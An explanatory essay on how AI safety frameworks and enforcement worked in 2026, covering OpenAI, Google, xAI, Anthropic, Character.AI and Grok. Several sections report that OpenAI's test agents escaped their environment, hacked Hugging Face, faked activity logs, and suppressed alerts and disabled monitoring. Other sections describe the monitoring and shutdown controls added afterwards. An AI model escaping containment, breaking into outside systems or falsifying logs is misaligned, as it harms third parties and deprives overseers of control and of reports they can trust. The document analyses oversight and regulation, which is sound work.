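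In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher says OpenAI's framework then called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, read the text and found no ambiguity.

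Even if OpenAI was right about what it meant, its reply shows a weakness in the rule. A safeguard may never take effect if it depends on an ability nobody can measure well, because the company can always say it has not seen enough evidence.

In the same month, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. When asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that its additional tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

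A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven. If Google did run good tests before the launch, its main failure was not disclosing them, but outsiders had no way to find out whether it had run them.

The clearest mismatch was at xAI. In August 2025, it published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. One score just under a limit does not prove manipulation, but the auditors in Gujarat reported many readings just under the limit, and repeating the test independently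 would be cheap.

Like the New York employers, all three companies said the rule did not cover their case. OpenAI said the model lacked a second ability, Google said the update was not a new model, and xAI said a coding tool was exempt. These explanations might be sincere, but each company was interpreting the rule for a model it wanted to release, and nobody independent could settle the dispute before the launch.

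Strict rules also put pressure on the people who apply them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

### Did conduct improve once promises became law?

SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI and Google released their disputed models after the law took effect, and it did not prevent either dispute. But a gap between a company's framework and its release can now be a legal violation as well as an embarrassment.

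The safety index allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Of the five American companies it graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta improved, OpenAI and xAI got worse, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind stayed the same. All five published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but the panel found that some of these lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker. It also found that four of the five companies, including Anthropic, had weakened earlier pledges to pause.

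So the documents got longer while the overall grades barely changed. Theory predicts roughly this result when a law requires plans but nobody checks whether companies follow them. But the comparison is crude, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, that could have lowered some grades, and SB 53 had been in force for only five months.

The law may even have discouraged specific promises. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much less detailed than Anthropic's voluntary policy, because it sorts risks into tiers without committing the company to particular safeguards at each tier. The law required Anthropic to follow only this framework, so the company could abandon its more detailed policy without legal consequences.

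A careful lawyer would recommend that arrangement because a vague framework is harder to violate. A minimum standard for all companies would remove most of the legal risk of being specific.

The EU's Code of Practice sets some minimum standards. One, quoted by METR, requires companies to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the Code in 2025. In summer 2026, the safety index's panel was still urging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numbers.

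This does not prove that they broke the Code. The panel applied its own interpretation of "measurable", and companies send the EU's AI Office documents that the public never sees. The Commission also could not fine anyone until August 2026, two months after the panel's evidence ends, so the next edition of the index will be a fairer test of the Code.

Cookie banners show that companies may not follow a law until a regulator penalizes them. Since May 2018, European privacy law has required websites to get valid consent for tracking. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined 680 British websites that used popular consent tools and found that only 11.8 percent met minimum legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. In January 2022, the French regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because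 refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. It gave both companies three months to fix this or pay €100,000 a day. That spring, Google began adding a button to reject all cookies.

### What an outsider can and cannot see

The French regulator's job was easy in one respect, because anyone with a web browser could count the clicks. Outsiders can also check compliance with some AI duties. They can see whether a company has published a framework, and they can run their own safety tests on a model already on sale. But only people inside the company can see how long testers had before a launch and whether anyone read their results.

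Studies based on public documents can therefore overrate a company that writes well but tests badly, and underrate one that does good work but says little about it. Underrating is probably less common among the large developers, which have good reason to advertise good work, but it is a real possibility for security.

Giving auditors access to AI companies would help, and a new organisation called AVERI is starting to build the expertise to audit them. But Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its own thin Frontier Compliance Framework. In American accounting, an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards that auditors apply, so companies aren't audited against standards they wrote themselves.

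The common objection that AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules is strong against a law that fixes a limit for a particular biology test, but much weaker against rules about how a company makes decisions. A law could set a minimum testing time before a launch, require each company to name a person who can stop a release, and make it record each time someone overrules that person. An auditor with access to the records could check all of this in a few days.

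## Enforcement against frontier AI developers in 2026

American officials used legal power against the two leading frontier developers in 2026. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, and California sued OpenAI in November. OpenAI's case left a detailed public record, so readers can compare the dates of its safety changes with the dates of the legal threats against it.

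### An attack below the reporting threshold

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. Agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that they accessed five customer datasets.

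OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance. Engineers had rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, and agents regained internet access that day.

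On 28 May, two days after that first unintended access, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers loss of control and incident response. OpenAI had a written process for incidents, but what one team saw in May did not lead to an effective response. This looks more like decoupling than deceit, because the people who approved the framework may have known nothing about the agents.

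SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Two of the law's four kinds of incident require death or injury, and a third requires catastrophic harm, which can mean more than $1 billion in damage even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI and Hugging Face reported no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

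Someone could argue that this fourth category applied, since the agents faked parts of their activity logs and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the state would still have had to show the greater risk of catastrophe. The emergency office told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. Seven months after the law took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". By then, the law had led companies to publish frameworks but had given the state little information about what was happening inside those companies.

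### What OpenAI changed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Officials | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | | Discloses its role in the attack |
| 7 August | | Delays Astra, an unreleased model, over its hacking ability |
| 10 August | California official calls the attack non-reportable under SB 53 | |
| 18 August | | Announces a two-week training pause and wider monitoring |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena, after a letter from several states earlier that month | |
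| 26 August | | Publishes its technical report on the attack |
| September | California announces an investigation and serves a subpoena on the 30th | Pauses its most capable models from the 20th until 1 October; publishes guidelines for safety cases on the 28th |
| 23 October | | Announces offline training environments |
| 9 November | | Announces Control Room, a system for stopping AI workloads |
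| 16 November | California sues | |
| 18 November | | Publishes an account of its safeguards from training to release |

Right after the attack, OpenAI first paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

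OpenAI had already been monitoring many of its training runs, but not the tests that led to the attack. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models, uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Monitoring $100 million of computing would therefore cost about $20 million, or 20 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

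In September, the monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The incident shows that the barriers OpenAI had strengthened in August still had a gap. It is also the best evidence that the monitoring was a real safety measure, because OpenAI stopped valuable work in response to an alarm.

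OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The decision resembles the hypothetical five-week delay used to distinguish real safety work from paperwork, and it may have cost far more.

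OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that by late October, the company was training frontier models without live internet access and having its strongest models try to break out of the new environments. In November, OpenAI added Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop the job. Frontier research models also halt if Control Room becomes unavailable. This safeguard matters because OpenAI had reported in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

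Safety cases are harder to judge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as an "aspirational north star" and offers initial guidelines. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November publication, OpenAI added that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before release. A weak version of this would only add documentation. The shelved release suggests that OpenAI's reviews can have consequences, but the reviewers still work for the company that wants to launch the model.

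### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that they misled the public by promising strict controls over experimental models while deliberately removing safeguards during tests and missing signs that agents had escaped. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and lists other targets of OpenAI's agents, including foreign government databases of health information. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

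OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the undisclosed cases may have been trivial. Bonta says the company refused to provide enough detail to tell and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Even so, the investigation obtained a figure that had not become public through SB 53 or OpenAI's voluntary reports.

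The two sides also appear to disagree about who noticed the attack first. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that after its own security alert on 19 July, it traced the activity to Hugging Face and notified the company. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Internal messages and testimony at a trial could settle the point, which would help show how good OpenAI's detection was.

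California is suing under two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither requires a catastrophe. The competition law also allows the state to challenge safety promises a company makes anywhere, including in blog posts and policies that weren't written to comply with SB 53. That could close the loophole that Anthropic's separate, thinner compliance framework seemed to open. But if the state wins, other developers might promise less.

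The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted one violation for each of a million customers who had relied on a misleading promise, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

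A court order might matter more than the fine. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. An order requiring monitored, isolated tests would let a court enforce safeguards that OpenAI can now abandon.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its stronger safeguards and its new process for disclosing model misbehavior. The objection has some merit, given the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. But prosecutors can't sue every company at once, and when American regulators fined one plant for water pollution, other plants in the state improved too.

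### Why OpenAI changed course

Most of these changes came before the lawsuit, so it did not cause them. OpenAI's publication two days after the suit also mostly described measures it had already announced. An earlier legal threat is a more plausible cause. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) mentions the multi-state letter sent in August, which may have reached OpenAI before it announced the new safeguards on 18 August. However, OpenAI had paused its riskiest research runs immediately after the attack, before the states wrote to it.

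The attack itself gave OpenAI strong reasons to act. The agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, so better containment would protect its property and research. The repairs also closely matched the failures. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running at the time. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to satisfy prosecutors, it could have started with cheaper measures.

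OpenAI nevertheless told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also credited tests suggesting that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy that had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. This explanation is plausible for the strictest rules, which applied to Astra, but OpenAI's announcement lists the attack first among the reasons for slowing down. A company that expects lawsuits also has a reason not to describe new safeguards as fixes for earlier failures.

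In February, OpenAI read an ambiguous safety rule in its own favor and released GPT-5.3-Codex. In its August decision on Astra, it complied with a rule that was much more expensive to follow. The voluntary policy existed both times, so the policy alone can't explain the difference. By August, the attack had happened and far more people were watching.

The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models eight weeks before OpenAI delayed Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI may have delayed the model to avoid being ordered to, though nothing in the public record proves this.

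Expected legislation could have had a similar effect. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, but after the attack they publicly called for a stronger SB 53. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure their systems. OpenAI's support for regulation may be sincere, but the company also has a commercial reason for it. Once OpenAI has paid for offline training and constant monitoring, it is at a disadvantage unless its rivals have to pay for them too.

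Customer pressure seems to explain less. The attack didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or interrupt its products. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. As the theory of externalities predicts, the company had put much stronger protection around the product it sold than around the experiments that ended up harming outsiders. Testers remove safeguards to see what a model can do, but that was no reason to leave the tests unmonitored.

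Investors may have had more influence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected share listings, and a second attack could have ruined OpenAI's listing. But the listing also gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, because a delayed model is bad news for a company about to sell shares. Pressure also came from more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, who signed a letter calling for slower development.

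On balance, the attack and the Astra tests best explain the changes made in July and August. Fear of government action probably helped keep the measures in place and extend them through the autumn, when OpenAI was under investigation and its rivals were still releasing models. OpenAI slowed down alone, while Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. OpenAI's slowdown only partly counts against the prediction that a developer would rarely accept a costly delay by itself, since OpenAI knew that officials might intervene.

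### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, but its reasons are harder to verify. They may have been partly commercial, since a model that tested badly on safety might also have disappointed customers. Outsiders also can't check whether training stopped for two weeks, whether the new environments are really offline, or how often staff pause work after an alert.

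The independent investigation covered only part of this. OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to records from 26 June to 13 July, a period that began a month after the first warnings and ended six days before OpenAI's security alert. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore help explain why the agents misbehaved, but not whether managers had responded properly.

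OpenAI's limits show how much an investigator gives up by depending on the company's permission, though they don't make the findings wrong, and OpenAI could have refused access altogether. A state with a subpoena can ask the questions OpenAI excluded, although Bonta's complaint suggests that the state may need a judge's help to get full answers.

An auditor could check whether OpenAI staff follow the pause rule by requesting every alert since August that they couldn't dismiss within 30 minutes, then looking for the matching pause in the company's computing records. Finding pauses for all ten alerts in a sample of ten would be good evidence that they do. If engineers had kept the work running in four of them, the rule would have little force in practice. The auditor could also send Control Room an unannounced stop order and time the response.

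### When Washington pulled Anthropic's models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as part of a licensing system in practice, even though a presidential order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Under that framework, the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

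A withdrawal is a much stronger sanction than anything in SB 53, because the models stop earning money at once and the loss grows every day. It is also fast. Anthropic's models were withdrawn and restored within 19 days, whereas California took almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure just to file its lawsuit.

A strong sanction doesn't necessarily improve safety. If Anthropic had to add a safeguard before officials would lift the order, the withdrawal worked like the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX. If it only had to reassure officials or agree to share information, the company lost 19 days of sales and its models may have been no safer afterwards. The dates alone don't show which happened.

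Critics can fairly object that such a power is opaque and leaves officials too much discretion. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding details of its testing framework in early November. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't design a model to meet it. It may benefit more from spending on good relations with officials than on testing, and it may hesitate to criticise a government that can take its products off the market.

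The government has a case for some secrecy, because publicly explaining exactly what a model can do might help attackers, and officials may rely on classified intelligence. But it could publish the standard, the procedure and the grounds for appeal without revealing any test results. Boeing, by contrast, knew what it had to show inspectors before it could build more aircraft.

Congress has had much less effect. Its members demanded important records from OpenAI after the attack, with little success, according to Mission Local. In Europe, the Commission gained its power to fine developers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Developers' duties under EU law already applied in July, but OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for conduct before 2 August. Later incidents would test enforcement more clearly. The AI Office starts by requesting documents that the public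 never sees, so an active investigation could look like inaction for months.

### California's bills for auditors inside the companies

On 7 December, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. The bill would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) names two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors.

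The extension to development addresses a gap the attack exposed. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. SB 53's main public report is due when a developer launches a model, so a developer never has to publish one for a model it keeps internal.

A permanent auditor would also have had a better chance than a visiting one. Less than two months passed between the agents' first unauthorized message, on 12 May, and their use of stolen Hugging Face credentials. An annual audit could easily have fallen outside that period. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the incident. It might have covered reporting the attack afterwards, but preventing the attack would have required someone to recognise the danger in the logs in May or June.

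Legislators narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections in the final amendments, but stronger protections might not have helped either. The team that noticed the agents in late May doesn't seem to have been silenced. Either the information didn't reach the people in charge of the July response, or they didn't realise what it meant. An auditor with access to both groups could have connected them, if the auditor knew enough about the systems to see why the information mattered.

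The auditors' effectiveness would depend largely on who can hire and dismiss them, as it did in Gujarat and at Boeing. Auditors who work beside the same engineers every day may also come to share their assumptions. Nuclear regulators face the same risk with resident inspectors, but those inspectors belong to an agency that can shut down a plant. An AI auditor who could only write reports would depend on someone with more power to read them in time.

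State Senator Josh Becker's bill, SB 27, would go much further than AB 1. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB* that it would limit the share of computing power that developers use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in AI research. The state could also limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports both bills, but thinks AB 1 has technical problems to fix and expects good objections to SB 27's main provisions.

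AB 1 would mainly improve detection, while SB 27 would impose a joint delay that competing developers can't easily arrange themselves. The spending minimum is the weakest part of SB 27 because companies can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. The delay would be easier to verify if inspectors could see which models a company's researchers were using. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

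These are all proposals, and California's legislators may remove the most demanding provisions before a bill becomes law, as they did with SB 53. The politics have changed since then, now that OpenAI is asking for stricter rules, but support for regulation in general doesn't guarantee support for on-site auditors.

Congress could also overrule the state. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had introduced it by early December. If it passed as written, it could stop California from enforcing parts of these bills. Bonta would still have a good argument that his lawsuit could continue, because unfair competition and public nuisance laws apply to every kind of business.

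## Enforcement over chatbots for minors and sexualised images

The problems at Character.AI and Elon Musk's X were public from the start, unlike the actions of OpenAI's escaped agents, which few outsiders could see. Families sued Character.AI after teenagers who had used its chatbots killed themselves. Governments took action against X, a social media platform, when users there used Musk's chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs. Both companies changed their products before any court had found them liable.

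### A year from the first lawsuit to the ban

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or build their own. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes later suits in which other families alleged that the platform gave children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence.

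In 2025, Senate Democrats questioned the company about its safety practices, 44 state attorneys general wrote an open letter to chatbot companies, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, but none of these steps carried a penalty.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, according to Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). Until then, these users could chat for up to two hours a day. Futurism reports that the company cited news coverage and questions from regulators as its reasons. In early 2026, it agreed to settle five of the families' cases, including Garcia's.

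Ending the chats was a substantive measure because it took the main product away from a whole group of customers. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, expected some of them to leave. According to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, he said the company had already lost much of its under-18 user base because of earlier protections, such as limits on romantic conversations.

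Those departures also made the ban cheaper. Minors hold about a tenth of the company's American accounts, based on figures in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Subscription revenue never exceeded $2.8 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). If minors brought in a tenth of that, the company gave up at most $3.4 million a year, and losing a single wrongful-death case could cost more. A frontier developer would have far more to lose by delaying its main product.

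### Whether the age checks work

The ban protects only the teenagers whom Character.AI can identify. According to *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, the company built a model that estimates a user's age partly from the characters the user chooses to talk to. Facial recognition and identity checks are the fallback. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the plan from the start, though child safety advocates praised the ban.

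Any such model will miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults. If it catches 90 percent of minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of adults, then among 21 million accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors, it would miss 210,000 minors, and 945,000 adults would have to prove their age. Adults who dislike the check may leave, so a company short of money has a reason to make the model flag fewer people, and nobody outside the company would notice.

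Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that teenagers complained loudly when they lost access, which is some evidence that the ban took effect. But teenagers who got past the checks had no reason to complain. A researcher could estimate how many did by opening test accounts, chatting as teenagers typically do, and counting how many of the accounts the system stopped.

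A check on X shows why this would be worth doing. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, examined the age gates meant to keep children on X away from pornography. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that accounts whose owners had never proved their age could still see the material, though only in certain circumstances. A casual tester could easily have missed the fault, which X fixed immediately after Ofcom raised it.

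The quality of the age checks now matters for privacy too. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform, including users' chat histories, up for sale. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) found that the draft contract omitted all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. Forty-two attorneys general then opposed the sale. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that a judge required Character.AI to name the investment firm behind a bidder called Smirks and Pangs.

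Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer. However, a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date and whom the model failed to identify as a minor would count as an adult, so the buyer would get those chats. The sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

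### What users and investors did to Character.AI

Character.AI's current chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. However, the accounts suggest that lawsuits did not destroy the business. In 2025, Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

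Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, when it was already popular and mostly unsupervised. It later ran short of cash. According to the court papers, the causes were high costs, weak revenue and the legal trouble, so the papers are poor evidence that investors were punishing it for harming children.

Users mostly pushed against safety measures. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a revolt over changes to the app, including frustrating guardrails, advertisements and usage limits. The stock-market studies suggest that companies lose more when they harm their own customers than when they harm strangers. But the customers Character.AI harmed were children, many of whom wanted more of the product. The parents who objected had little business to withdraw, but they could sue.

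Lawsuits are limited when the defendant has little money left. Character.AI reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and anyone with an unsettled claim may now have to compete with its other creditors for payment. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant can't pay the full damages it owes, and here it arose without a catastrophe.

The teenagers whom Character.AI turned away may also have moved to less safe chatbot sites. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) profiled one such site, OpenCharacter, which a man ran alone until he sold it. It has 100,000 users and lets them plug in models without safety guardrails. A state can negotiate with one large company, but it would have to take action against dozens of sites like this.

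### Ten days in January

In late 2025, anyone on X could have Grok alter a photograph of a real person. The non-profit AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week ending 1 January 2026. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images Grok produced at 23,000 or more.

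X first responded with a warning to users that left Grok itself unchanged. In a statement from its safety account, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the company said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond, as Mann reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* suggested Britain could block it next. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California and the EU also opened investigations that month.

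By 15 January, ten days after Ofcom first contacted it, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept investigating.

The law is the best explanation for one part of X's fix, its use of geoblocking, which restricts a feature according to the user's location. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that X used geoblocking to stop people generating such images in places where they are illegal. A company worried mainly about its reputation would have had little reason to limit the block to those places. The evidence isn't conclusive, because campaigners and politicians were criticising X in the same days.

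X also limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. Payment details make an abuser easier to trace. The restriction also meant that X would earn money from everyone who kept using the tools.

### Whether Grok's restrictions held

Five months later, the magazine WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI, Grok's developer, then removed the images that the journalists had found. Hosting old images is different from creating new ones, so the finding doesn't show that the January restrictions had stopped working. But xAI had apparently searched its own service less carefully than the journalists had.

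In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). A court order would matter because X and xAI chose the January restrictions themselves and could loosen them once attention faded.

The official cases have moved much more slowly than the company did. Ofcom's investigation was still open in mid-October, nine months after it began, with no provisional finding. By then, Ofcom had dropped the questions about children's access to pornography, without clearing X, to concentrate on illegal content. The European Commission had not decided its case by early December. Focal News' *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's xAI and X Over Grok's Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the two states sued Musk's companies on 23 November, seeking penalties and court orders under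 ordinary consumer protection laws. The attorneys general allege that the companies deliberately removed safeguards. The companies say they condemn such content and will pursue the people who make it, according to Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026).

### Three risk reports that never mentioned Grok

X had already filed three reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle read the reports and found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that for most of 2025, Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people, at a service with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

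Frontier developers could repeat this kind of paper compliance. A company that writes its own risk assessment also chooses what it covers, and the easiest way to get a reassuring result is to leave out the dangerous product. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to leave out the AI tools they build into their services.

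The Commission has already penalised a thin risk assessment in another case, fining the shopping platform Temu €200 million after the company relied on general information about e-commerce and did not examine its own service. Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) also notes that the Commission provisionally called Meta's assessment of young children's access "incomplete and arbitrary". These cases show that a regulator can judge the quality of a company's risk analysis, at least when it has outside evidence for comparison, which may not exist for a frontier model that only its developer has tested.

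The EU has meanwhile banned AI tools that undress people, starting in early December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules when it hasn't enforced the old ones. But a regulator can apply the ban without first settling what X should have included in its risk reports.

### The money behind the images

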